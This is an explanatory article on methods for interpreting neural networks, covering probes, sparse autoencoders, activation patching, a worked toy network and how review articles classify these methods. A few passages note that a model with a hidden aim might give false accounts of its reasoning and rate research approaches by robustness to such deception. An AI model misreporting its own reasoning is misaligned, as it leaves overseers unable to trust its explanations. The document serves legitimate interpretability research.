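# Methods for interpreting deep neural networks: how reviews classify them and how their results are tested

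## What it means to interpret a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set by an automatic training process, rather than from rules written by a programmer. These networks label photographs, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers can look up every number, but a large network has billions of them, and nothing indicates what each one does. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what a network computes and why it produces the outputs it does.

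*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms people can understand. An explanation is the claim such a process produces, for instance that a certain neuron detects dogs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can behave identically on a test while one relies on features that hold up elsewhere and the other on a brittle shortcut. One reason to want an explanation is that, if true, it could tell such networks apart.

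### Neurons, layers and transformers

A network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The activations of one layer on a given input form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

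Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly comparing its outputs with the desired ones and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still differ from one input to the next.

Some neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features as well as studying individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons.

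Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, two kinds of component add to that vector. An attention head computes how much weight to give each token up to and including the current one, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current token's vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary neurons, processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. Apart from some rescaling, the final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of the components' outputs, so researchers can examine what any single head contributed. The model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

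### The methods that recur

Attribution methods score how much each input, or each inner component, contributed to an output. Many use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. These methods take little compute because one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every pixel or token. Räuker and colleagues note that these scores are only as valid as the straight-line approximation behind them.

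Feature visualisation uses an optimiser to construct an input that excites a chosen neuron as much as possible. A researcher then looks at the resulting picture and guesses what the neuron detects. A simpler method searches a dataset for the images that excite the neuron most. Räuker and colleagues cite work in which such natural images helped people predict a neuron's responses better than synthetic ones did.

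A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain enough information to predict the property. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without such labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to name each direction from the inputs on which it is active.

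Other methods change part of the computation and measure the effect. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a neutral value, usually zero or the average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces it with the value the component takes on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A researcher can save activations from "The Louvre is in", paste them into the Colosseum run one component at a time, and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". A component that shifts the answer deals with the landmark. If the activations come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead, the procedure locates components that track the language of the prompt. Ablation disturbs everything a component carries, so it cannot separate landmark processing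 from language processing.

Researchers usually use such experiments to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they hold responsible for one behaviour. One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers have traced this behaviour to a few dozen attention heads. Review articles classify all these methods in several ways, such as by the part of the network they describe or by whether they apply during or after training.

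### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network is simple enough that nobody needs a method to understand it, which makes it a good place to see what the methods do. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden units:

h1 = x1, h2 = x1, h3 = x2

The network outputs y = min(1, h1 + h2). A single ReLU can cap the sum at 1, because min(1, s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s). The unit h3 is not connected to the output. Since h1 and h2 are redundant copies of x1, the network computes min(1, 2·x1) and ignores x2.

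A researcher who does not have the formula might study the network at x1 = x2 = 1, where all three hidden units and y equal 1.

| Procedure | What happens inside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the gradient of y with respect to x1 | h1 + h2 = 2, far above the cap, so a tiny change in x1 does not reach y | gradient is 0 |
| Set x1 to 0 | h1 + h2 = 0 + 0 | y drops from 1 to 0 |
| Ablate h1 | h1 + h2 = 0 + 1 | y stays at 1 |
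| Ablate h1 and h2 together | h1 + h2 = 0 + 0 | y drops from 1 to 0 |
| Train a probe to read x2 from h3 | h3 = x2 | every reading is correct |

The gradient makes x1 look irrelevant, but removing x1 makes it look like the only input that matters. Somebody who ablates the hidden units one at a time will find none that matters, and somebody with only the probe may well suppose that the network uses x2. Every row is correct, and the mistakes come from reading a result as the answer to a broader question. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which differs from the effect of a large one. Ablating h1 measures the effect of losing it while h2 can still compensate. The probe measures what h3 contains, whether or not anything downstream depends on it.

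The gradient's failure has long been well understood. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a similar network, in which two separate inputs feed a capped sum. Even setting one input to 0 doesn't change that network's output, because the other input keeps the sum at the cap. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference input and divides up the whole difference in output. With x1 = x2 = 0 as the reference, h1 + h2 rises by 2 and the output by 1, so DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 each to h1 and h2, and correctly assigns 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. But if the reference is x1 = 0.5, the output there is already 1, so there is no difference to divide and x1 again scores 0. Shrikumar and colleagues say that the choice of reference is critical and that a good one depends on knowledge of the subject.

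The result of patching also depends on the starting point. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network's output is h1 OR h2. Pasting h1 = 0 into the run where x1 is 1 has no effect, but pasting h1 = 1 into the run where x1 is 0 changes y from 0 to 1. So h1 is sufficient but not necessary for the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this asymmetry for OR-like arrangements and advise researchers to consider it when choosing the direction of patching.

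### The same discrepancies in trained networks

One might suspect that a toy built to mislead proves little about real models. Most of its traps have turned up in them, however.

A probe can recover a property from a network that does not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose training task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a sentence, with networks whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to pick the correct value out of about 50 candidates. When it picked the wrong one, the correct value was often still present in its final layer but did not determine the output. A probe on that layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the chance rate.

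*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how much of what a probe relies on also drives the model's behaviour. The probe classified statements as true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. The experiment used an SAE to split the probe into features, then ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1% for random ones. A probe direction can thus include some of what the model uses, along with much that it does not.

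Ablating a component can have little effect even when the component matters, because others may compensate for its loss. In a GPT-2 Small circuit, three attention heads called "name movers" help to write the correct name into the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the correct name leads its competitor by 2.57 logits in the intact model, and that ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate ablations added up. Backup paths also cause problems for automated circuit searches. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that OR arrangements in language models typically link backup paths for the same function. A search for the smallest circuit that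 reproduces a behaviour is likely to drop one of these paths, since the other is enough.

### From hypothesis to finding

Räuker and colleagues argue that interpretability techniques "generate hypotheses - not conclusions". A gradient map, a picture from feature visualisation or a successful probe suggests a claim about the network. The claim becomes a finding when it yields a prediction that could have failed and a test confirms that prediction. Räuker and colleagues add that even then, the finding holds only for the kind of data used in the test.

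In the toy network, ablating h3 never changes y, so the output does not depend on x2 through h3. The network fails when h1 and h2 are both ablated, which contradicts the idea, suggested by single ablations, that they are unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly separate exploratory experiments from confirmatory ones. Exploratory experiments test components one at a time to find candidates. Confirmatory experiments patch many components at once, typically everything outside the proposed circuit, to check whether the behaviour survives as the explanation predicts.

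The more a claim asserts, the more checking it needs. The weakest claim is that information is present, for example that x2 can be read from h3. A stronger claim is that a component affects the output, which takes an intervention to support. Correlation is not enough, because if x1 and x2 happened to be equal throughout a dataset, h3 would predict y perfectly without influencing it. The strongest claim describes a mechanism, meaning what each part computes and how the parts produce the output.

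Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of refusal, a chatbot's declining of harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to trick the model. Barez and colleagues likewise say that claiming an intervention succeeded is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism precisely.

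The toy network shows why a gap remains. Every intervention in the table would give the same result if the output were the larger of h1 and h2 instead of their capped sum. But when both units equal 0.3, the capped sum is 0.6 and the maximum is 0.3. The gradient at x1 = 1 also differs, since it is zero under the capped sum and would be 1 under the maximum. The zero gradient is therefore good evidence about the mechanism, even though it is useless for measuring whether x1 matters.

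One current dispute of this kind concerns the backup heads. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant parts that become active when the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They weakened a component's signal in steps instead of deleting it, mostly in four larger language models judging statements true or false. A part that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal is weakened past some threshold, and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 downstream parts they examined changed along a straight line. On this account, many of these parts always oppose the upstream component, and ablation removes what they were opposing. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit the line, and all seven oppose the signal. This is fairly strong evidence that those seven don't switch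 on, but it leaves the other three undecided. The toy network shows a further possibility, in which h2 neither switches on nor opposes anything. It outputs 1 before and after h1 is removed, and only the cap on the output hides the damage.

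## How review articles sort the methods

Review articles group interpretability methods so that readers can find the ones that suit their purpose. Reviews from 2020 to 2026 rely mainly on six distinctions. Each distinction applies to every method, so two reviews can put the same method in different categories without contradicting each other. For example, a gradient map of one photograph is post hoc, local and an attribution.

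### Six axes

The most common distinction is between post hoc and intrinsic methods. A post hoc method applies to an already trained network. A linear probe is an example, since training the probe leaves the network's own weights unchanged. An intrinsic method changes the network's architecture or training to make it easier to explain. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores a fixed list of human concepts, then computes its answer from those scores. A model that identifies birds might score wing colour and beak shape, and a user who notices a wrong score can correct it and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues contrast this constraint on meaning with constraints on structure, such as training a sparse network, in which most weights are zero. A concept bottleneck suits tasks whose relevant concepts can be listed in advance, and it loses accuracy if the list is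 incomplete. A sparse network can learn features that nobody listed, but researchers still have to identify them.

A local explanation covers one input, for example by marking the pixels that led a network to label a photograph "zebra". A global explanation covers the network's behaviour in general, for example with a decision tree that approximates the whole network. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, treat this as a scale and put if-then rules that hold only for inputs similar to the one being explained in a semi-local middle. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, relate the scale to the needs of different users. A doctor wants the reasons for one patient's diagnosis, while a zoologist may want to know which features the network associates with a whole species of bird.

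Attribution is usually local, but it can be global. Zhang and colleagues describe testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which starts from pictures with and without stripes. It finds a plane that separates the two groups in the activation space of a hidden layer and uses the direction perpendicular to that plane to represent stripes. It then measures how much the "zebra" score changes, on average, when the activations move a tiny step in that direction. The result is global because it concerns stripes and zebras in general.

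Some methods work on any model, and others only on certain architectures. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs nothing except the model's outputs. It makes altered copies of an input, for instance by hiding patches of an image, and fits a simple model g to the network's responses. It chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the network, L measures how badly g matches f on the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. In the toy network from the previous section, a researcher could apply LIME at x1 = x2 = 1 by switching each input on or off. The output is 1 whenever x1 is on and 0 whenever it is off, so a linear model with weight 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 fits perfectly. The same result would follow for any network with those four outputs, whatever its hidden units do.

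Grad-CAM, by contrast, needs a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a map of where it is active. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, then sums the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap. Zhang and colleagues note that methods with access to gradients or weights are usually more efficient than model-agnostic ones.

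A method can explain anything from one neuron to the whole network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of mechanistic work, ranges from single neurons through attention heads and layers to circuits. Feature visualisation typically describes one neuron. LIME treats the whole network as a single function and does not describe its parts.

Explanations also range in form from examples to logical rules. An example might be the training photograph whose removal would most change a prediction, while a rule specifies which inputs lead to which answer.

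Finally, reviews sort methods by procedure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka separate observation from intervention. Training a probe is observation, because the network runs as usual, while activation patching is intervention. Wan and colleagues divide procedures into association, intervention and counterfactual. These categories come from the "ladder of causation", which ranks causal questions by how much is needed to answer them.

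### What kind of explanation comes out

Zhang and colleagues classify methods on three axes: passive or active (their words for post hoc and intrinsic), local to global, and type of explanation. From least to most explicit, they rank the types as examples, attribution, hidden semantics (an account of what some neuron or layer represents), and logical rules. The ranking follows from their definition of an explanation, which ideally is a rule or something a person can turn into one. A heatmap is only a mask over an image, so the viewer has to infer that the network chose a class because of the highlighted region.

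Rules are also hard to obtain from large networks. Many early methods derive them from the weights. If a network has n true-or-false inputs, a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 3ⁿ combinations to search. The early KT algorithm reduces this to 2ⁿ by using the signs of the weights. An input with a positive weight can help activate a neuron only by being true, so the search can skip rules that require it to be false. For 20 inputs, this leaves about a million combinations instead of 3.5 billion, but even a small photograph has hundreds of pixels. Zhang and colleagues think a single decision tree is unlikely to approximate a modern deep network faithfully. They observe that newer methods tend to produce rules that cover one example or a group of similar examples.

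Zhang and colleagues combine their three axes into a grid of 24 cells, partly to reveal gaps. Ten cells list no method of their own. No cell for active methods contains more than two, while the cell for passive, local attribution contains about a dozen. They conclude that active methods are underexplored.

The scheme is most useful to readers who know what kind of explanation they need. Zhang and colleagues suggest local explanations for credit or insurance decisions, where each prediction matters, and global ones for fields such as genomics, where an explanation may reveal something new about the subject. The scheme has no axis for whether a method observes a network or intervenes in it, and it mostly leaves out recurrent networks and image generators.

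Wan and colleagues adapt the same approach for developers of image recognition systems. They tag each method by its intent (passive or active), its object (local to global), its presentation (such as single numbers, attention maps or exemplars) and its methodology. They acknowledge that these tags depend on one another. For example, attribution and perturbation methods are the most suitable for a developer who wants a heatmap for one image from an already trained classifier, which leaves little choice of methodology. The review covers language mainly where it helps to explain what a vision system recognises.

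Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, cover only networks that produce an explanation together with each prediction. They distinguish five kinds, according to whether the explanation consists of attributions, transparent functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. A prototype network, for example, compares the input with typical cases that it learned during training. In one family of attribution-based networks, the output has the form

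f(x) = α1(x)·x1 + … + αN(x)·xN + constant.

This looks like a linear model, except that the network computes new coefficients for every input. The formula alone does not make the coefficients meaningful. For example, it can represent the product x1·x2 with α1 = x2 and α2 = 0, which gives x1 all the credit, or with α1 = 0 and α2 = x1, which gives x2 all the credit. Designers therefore add constraints. The self-explaining neural network (SENN) keeps the coefficients close to the gradient, so that each coefficient approximates how fast the output changes with the corresponding input. Neither way of writing the product satisfies this constraint, because each sets one coefficient to zero where the gradient is generally not zero. The survey by Ji and colleagues is much more useful to people who can still choose an architecture than to those who have to explain an existing model.

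### Which part of the network

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they help to explain: weights, individual neurons, subnetworks, or the representations formed by a layer's activations. They then separate intrinsic from post hoc methods. They chose this order because, they argue, how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer with a particular goal than whether it applies during or after training.

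To interpret weights, a researcher can train a mask that switches off as many weights as possible while the network still performs well on a chosen set of inputs, such as pictures of dogs. The remaining weights are the ones that matter for dogs. There are more methods for neurons, including feature visualisation, ablation and network dissection. Network dissection uses images whose pixels people have labelled by concept. It marks the regions of each image where a neuron is strongly active and compares them with the regions labelled "car", for example. The score is the area of their overlap divided by the total area they cover, so 1 would mean a perfect match.

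Methods for subnetworks include circuit analysis and training a network to be sparse or modular. Methods for representations include probes, concept bottleneck models, and searches for directions that correspond to concepts.

Räuker and colleagues also describe hazards in interpreting some parts of a network. Engineers can often remove most of a network's weights with little or no loss in performance, so an explanation of one of these "frivolous" weights may describe something that makes no difference. Neurons can also be frivolous, because they are either prunable or redundant. Ablating a prunable neuron, such as h3 in the toy network, does no harm. A neuron is redundant if an engineer can remove it by adjusting other weights. In the toy network, h2 is redundant because deleting it and doubling the weight from h1 to the output leaves the network's function unchanged.

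Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features, so someone who finds one of these features may mistake it for the neuron's whole role. Räuker and colleagues add that attackers can exploit such neurons to construct inputs that fool the network.

This scheme is for engineers who want to debug or modify a network and need to know what they can do with a given part of it. It deliberately excludes methods that explain outputs in terms of inputs and methods that treat the network as a black box, so it does not cover LIME or Grad-CAM.

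### Steps in reverse engineering

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying a network's mechanisms. Reverse engineering starts by dividing the network into components, then tries to work out what each one does. Concept-based interpretability starts from a human concept and looks for components that correspond to it.

The case for reverse engineering is that a network may not use the concepts people expect. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do this by carrying digits, but the transformer used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. A researcher who searched its activations only for carried digits would have missed the mechanism. But someone who wants to monitor a model for one concept may not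 need to understand the rest of it.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. Decomposition is difficult because the obvious units, such as neurons and attention heads, are often polysemantic. Older statistical techniques, such as principal component analysis, find directions in activation space instead, but no more directions than the space has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than there are dimensions, which is possible if each feature is rarely active. SAEs became popular because their dictionaries can contain more directions than there are dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues point out that SAEs still decompose only the activations, although the weights implement the mechanism.

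In the description step, researchers work out what makes a component active and what happens when it is. To study the causes, they look at inputs that activate the component strongly, construct such inputs by feature visualisation, or use attribution. To study the effects, they can use the logit lens, which applies a language model's final conversion step to an intermediate vector to show which next tokens that vector would make most likely. They can also patch activations, or add a steering vector to the activations while the model runs to push its output towards a certain behaviour, such as refusing requests. In the validation step, they test whether the description makes correct predictions, and return to an earlier step if it doesn't.

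Projects often combine the two approaches. In a typical search for a circuit, a researcher picks a task, treats the model's components as a graph, finds the parts of the graph that matter for the task, and then repeatedly proposes and tests descriptions of those parts. Sharkey and colleagues note that choosing the task is a concept-based step because it depends on how people divide up what the model does. The search for the name circuit in GPT-2 Small began this way, with a task the researchers had defined.

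Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide mechanistic work by task. Feature localisation finds the components responsible for a feature, circuit discovery finds connected structures, and feature disentanglement separates the features combined in polysemantic neurons. Their review includes pseudo-code for the main techniques and suits newcomers who want to try them. Sharkey and colleagues write mainly for researchers who are deciding which problem to work on. Neither scheme is much help to a loan applicant or patient who wants an explanation of one decision.

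### Kinds of evidence and research goals

Barez and colleagues sort methods by the evidence they provide. They separate five families:

- Behavioural methods, such as benchmarks, examine only inputs and outputs.
- Input attribution, such as LIME and Grad-CAM, identifies which inputs matter.
- Concept-based methods, such as concept bottleneck models, describe or constrain a network in terms of concepts.
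- Probing tests what information somebody can read from the activations.
- Mechanistic methods, such as SAEs and circuit discovery, aim to show how the network computes its output.

Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions. Whether a method qualifies can therefore depend on how a researcher uses it. An ordinary probe does not qualify, but it becomes part of a mechanistic analysis if the researcher changes the activations along the probe's direction and measures the effect. Methods that trace a behaviour to particular training examples generally meet neither condition, but the review covers them because researchers increasingly use them to check hypotheses about where a behaviour came from.

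This scheme helps readers decide whether a less intensive method is enough. Behavioural tests are fast and can cover many situations, while attribution is useful for debugging. Mechanistic analysis takes more computation and researcher time. Barez and colleagues consider it most necessary for questions such as whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. They focus on transformers and discuss LIME and concept bottleneck models only briefly.

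They also describe six research orientations, which differ in aim more than in technique. The ratings below are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Orientation | Aim | Typical tools | Scalability | Robustness to deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer soon, without full understanding | Steering vectors, probes, behavioural tests | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand the model's computation completely | Circuit discovery with increasingly strict tests | Low | High |
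| Developmental | Explain how representations and abilities form during training | Mathematical analysis of training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and influence behaviour through training | Comparison of saved training stages, changes to training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Training models to report on their own processing | High | Low |
| Automated | Analyse more components than people could by hand | SAEs, language-model agents | Medium | Low |

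Automated work is an orientation that can reuse a method from elsewhere, such as the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which extracts features from a model. A language model is given texts on which a feature is active and generates a description of the feature, such as "Python code that opens files". Another language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts, and the correlation between the predicted and real activations is the description's score. Nobody has to inspect each feature, but a systematic bias in the describing model can affect every feature it labels.

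Ambitious work is the only orientation with a high rating for robustness to deception, but it has a low rating for scalability. Barez and colleagues say that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. Introspective work has a high rating for scalability and a low one for robustness to deception. Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain an answer, but a model with a hidden aim might give a false account. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses to test with other methods. They also say that a project can follow several orientations at once.

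### Eight methods in three schemes

The table below places eight methods in three of these schemes. An asterisk means that the placement is based on the review's definitions because the review does not classify the method.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Räuker and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Passive, attribution, local | Out of scope | Description: causes of activation |
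| LIME | Passive, attribution, local | Out of scope | Description: causes of activation |
| Linear probe | Passive, hidden semantics, global* | Representations, post hoc | Concept-based |
| Feature visualisation | Passive, hidden semantics, global | Neurons, post hoc | Description: causes of activation |
| SAE | Passive, hidden semantics, global* | Representations, post hoc* | Decomposition |
| Activation patching | Passive, attribution, local* | Neurons, post hoc* | Description: downstream effects |
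| Concept bottleneck | Active, hidden semantics, global* | Representations, intrinsic | Concept-based, intrinsic |
| Steering vector | Passive, hidden semantics, global* | Representations, post hoc* | Description: downstream effects |

Zhang and Räuker each put linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the same category, as post hoc methods that concern what a layer represents. Sharkey and colleagues separate them because only probes start from a concept that someone has chosen. This difference matters more than the similarities for a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for.

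LIME and Grad-CAM occupy the same position in all three columns, although LIME works with any model and Grad-CAM needs access to a convolutional network's internals. None of the three schemes uses this difference as a main criterion. Someone who can only send inputs to a company's model and read its outputs could use LIME but not Grad-CAM.

Half of the methods in Zhang's scheme fall into the category of passive, global hidden semantics. In 2020 this category mostly contained methods for finding out what neurons in image classifiers detect. It now also covers much of the work on language models, but it does not distinguish between reading a direction in a model's activations and using that direction to change the model's behaviour.

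### From image classifiers to language models

The reviews' examples show how research interests have moved from images toward language models and transformers. Zhang and colleagues illustrated their scheme mainly with pictures of animals and reported that work on the meaning of hidden neurons came mostly from computer vision. Two years later, Räuker and colleagues devoted a subsection to tokens and attention in transformers and noted that most probing studies concerned language models. The 2026 review by Barez and colleagues focused mainly on transformers.

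Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones in mechanistic research from 2020 to 2023. Only the first, which introduced the idea of circuits, concerns an image classifier (InceptionV1). Most of the others concern language models such as GPT-2, or small transformers built for experiments. Sharkey and colleagues link this shift to a change in the questions researchers asked. Researchers studying large networks had mostly asked why a model made a particular decision, but models such as GPT-3 led them to ask how a model solves a whole class of problems.

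Mechanistic research also grew during this period, though from a small base. In the Web of Science database, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 publications under "mechanistic interpretability" for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. For "explainable artificial intelligence", they found 934, 1,274 and 1,963 in the same years. The mechanistic counts are probably too low, because many mechanistic researchers publish on blogs and forums that the database does not cover. The counts also do not separate research on images from research on language, so they are not evidence of the change in subject.

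Mechanistic research began with vision models and now focuses mostly on language models. Other researchers were already studying language models before this shift. Barez and colleagues date the most productive period of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers tested what networks had learned about grammar and sentence structure. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, when researchers who had studied circuits in vision models turned to transformers, some language specialists accused them of rediscovering existing methods. Work on images has also continued, as the 2025 review by Wan and colleagues shows.

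The move also affected which methods researchers use. Feature visualisation works well on images because an optimiser can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount. Text consists of separate tokens that can't be adjusted gradually, so researchers who study language models rely more on existing texts that activate a component strongly. By mid-2024 they were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters. The 2026 review by Barez and colleagues also covers methods that turn a model's activations directly into written descriptions, which the 2020 scheme does not include.

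## Where the categories break down

A classification is easiest to use when every method fits exactly one category and each division follows one principle. Shelves marked "novels", "French" and "large" sort books by genre, language and size at once, so a large French novel belongs on three shelves and a small German dictionary on none. Many taxonomies of interpretability methods have similar faults.

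### Checks on published taxonomies

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and found faults in all of them. Some are redundant because their distinctions partly overlap. For example, a method that works on any model cannot depend on a special architecture or form of training, so it is always post hoc. A taxonomy that uses both distinctions therefore has an empty category for methods that work on any model but are not post hoc. Other taxonomies are incomplete. One divides methods into gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based, which leaves no place for methods based on attention weights.

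Taxonomies can also be inconsistent, with categories based on different criteria. Søgaard's examples include the explanation types that Zhang and colleagues use. "Hidden semantics" refers to the part of the model under study, while "examples" and "rules" are forms an explanation can take. A rule that describes what a hidden neuron detects would fit both "hidden semantics" and "rules."

Søgaard also objects to the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods, which most of the ten taxonomies use. "Post hoc" means after the network has processed an input when it describes a local method such as a gradient map, but after training when it describes a global method such as a probe. The boundary is also blurred, because a researcher could train a probe alongside the network during the last pass through the training data.

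Six methods appeared in more than one of these taxonomies, which disagreed about four of them. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, found similar disagreements in eleven papers from 2019 to 2021:

| Method | One classification | Another classification |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based | Uses the network's structure |
| Integrated gradients, which averages gradients on a path from a reference input to the actual one | Gradient-based | Perturbation-based |
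| TCAV | Concept model | Meta-explanation, which combines other explanations |
| Counterfactual explanation, such as the income at which a bank would have granted a loan | Local explanation | Example-based explanation |

Either label suits both methods in the first two rows, so the rows contradict each other less than they appear to. Both methods compare an input with a reference, which resembles a perturbation, and pass values backwards through the network, which relies on the network's structure.

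Speith attributes these problems mostly to the field's youth and rapid growth, but advises particular caution with taxonomies that mix several principles. Four of the papers list "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual explanation" and "local explanation" as parallel categories, as if a method could belong to only one of them. LIME plausibly belongs to all four, because it fits a simpler model, scores the features, can display the scores as a highlighted image, and explains a single prediction.

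The proposed repairs differ in how many dimensions they use. Søgaard keeps only two. A method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, as a probe does, and local otherwise. It is backward if it passes gradients or similar quantities back through the network, and forward otherwise. Speith prefers more dimensions, including separate ones for how a method works and what it produces, and lets a method belong to several categories within one dimension. More dimensions make a scheme more complete but harder to take in. Speith notes that one earlier proposal has over 30 dimensions and no longer gives an overview.

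Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed more than 70 surveys and merged their terms into one scheme. They replace the division between intrinsic and post hoc with four categories:

- An intrinsically interpretable model is transparent as a whole, like a small decision tree.
- A blended model combines transparent parts with opaque ones.
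- A self-explaining model outputs an explanation along with its prediction.
- A post hoc method derives an explanation from a separate helper model.

Some methods fall between these categories. Schwalbe and Finzel list semantic bottleneck networks as self-explaining, but these start as ordinary trained networks. Engineers then insert a layer whose dimensions represent concepts and train the network further.

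### Cases that fit several categories

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it runs, but researchers usually inspect them afterwards, so Räuker and colleagues label the study of attention both intrinsic and post hoc. Schwalbe and Finzel list attention maps as a kind of self-explanation, as do Ji and colleagues, who treat the weights as attributions. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of the credit, but researchers have long disputed whether they should be read that way. Some of the networks in these two reviews have attention modules that designers added to make the network explain itself, whereas language models have attention because it helps them predict text. A scheme that classifies methods by component alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

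A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is post hoc for the network under study, but it is also a trained network, so its features depend on two training runs. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or have no causal role. A researcher who finds an interesting feature therefore has to check that it comes from the original network rather than the SAE. Engineers can also train a network to have sparse features from the start, which Barez and colleagues count as interpretability by design, so the same idea falls into both categories.

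Steering vectors can change a model's behaviour without explaining it. If an engineer adds a vector to a chatbot's activations only to make it refuse more requests, nobody learns much about the computation. The same operation tests a claim about what that direction represents if a researcher used the claim to predict the change. Barez and colleagues point out that, conversely, identifying a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee that anyone can reliably control the behaviour.

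A model's account of its own reasoning is intrinsic in the sense that the model itself produces it. Räuker and colleagues call a model self-explaining if it produces an explanation of its reasoning that people can easily understand. Their definition does not require the explanation to be true. Schwalbe and Finzel describe a system that adds a text generator to an image classifier. The generator uses the classifier's features and prediction, but its training rewards sentences that distinguish the predicted class from others. It could learn to mention a bird's red crest because the species has one, even if the classifier relied on the background.

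Ji and colleagues separate explain-then-predict models from predict-and-explain models. Reasoning that a language model writes before it answers becomes part of its input and can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Ji and colleagues caution that even reasoning written first may not reflect how the model reached its output.

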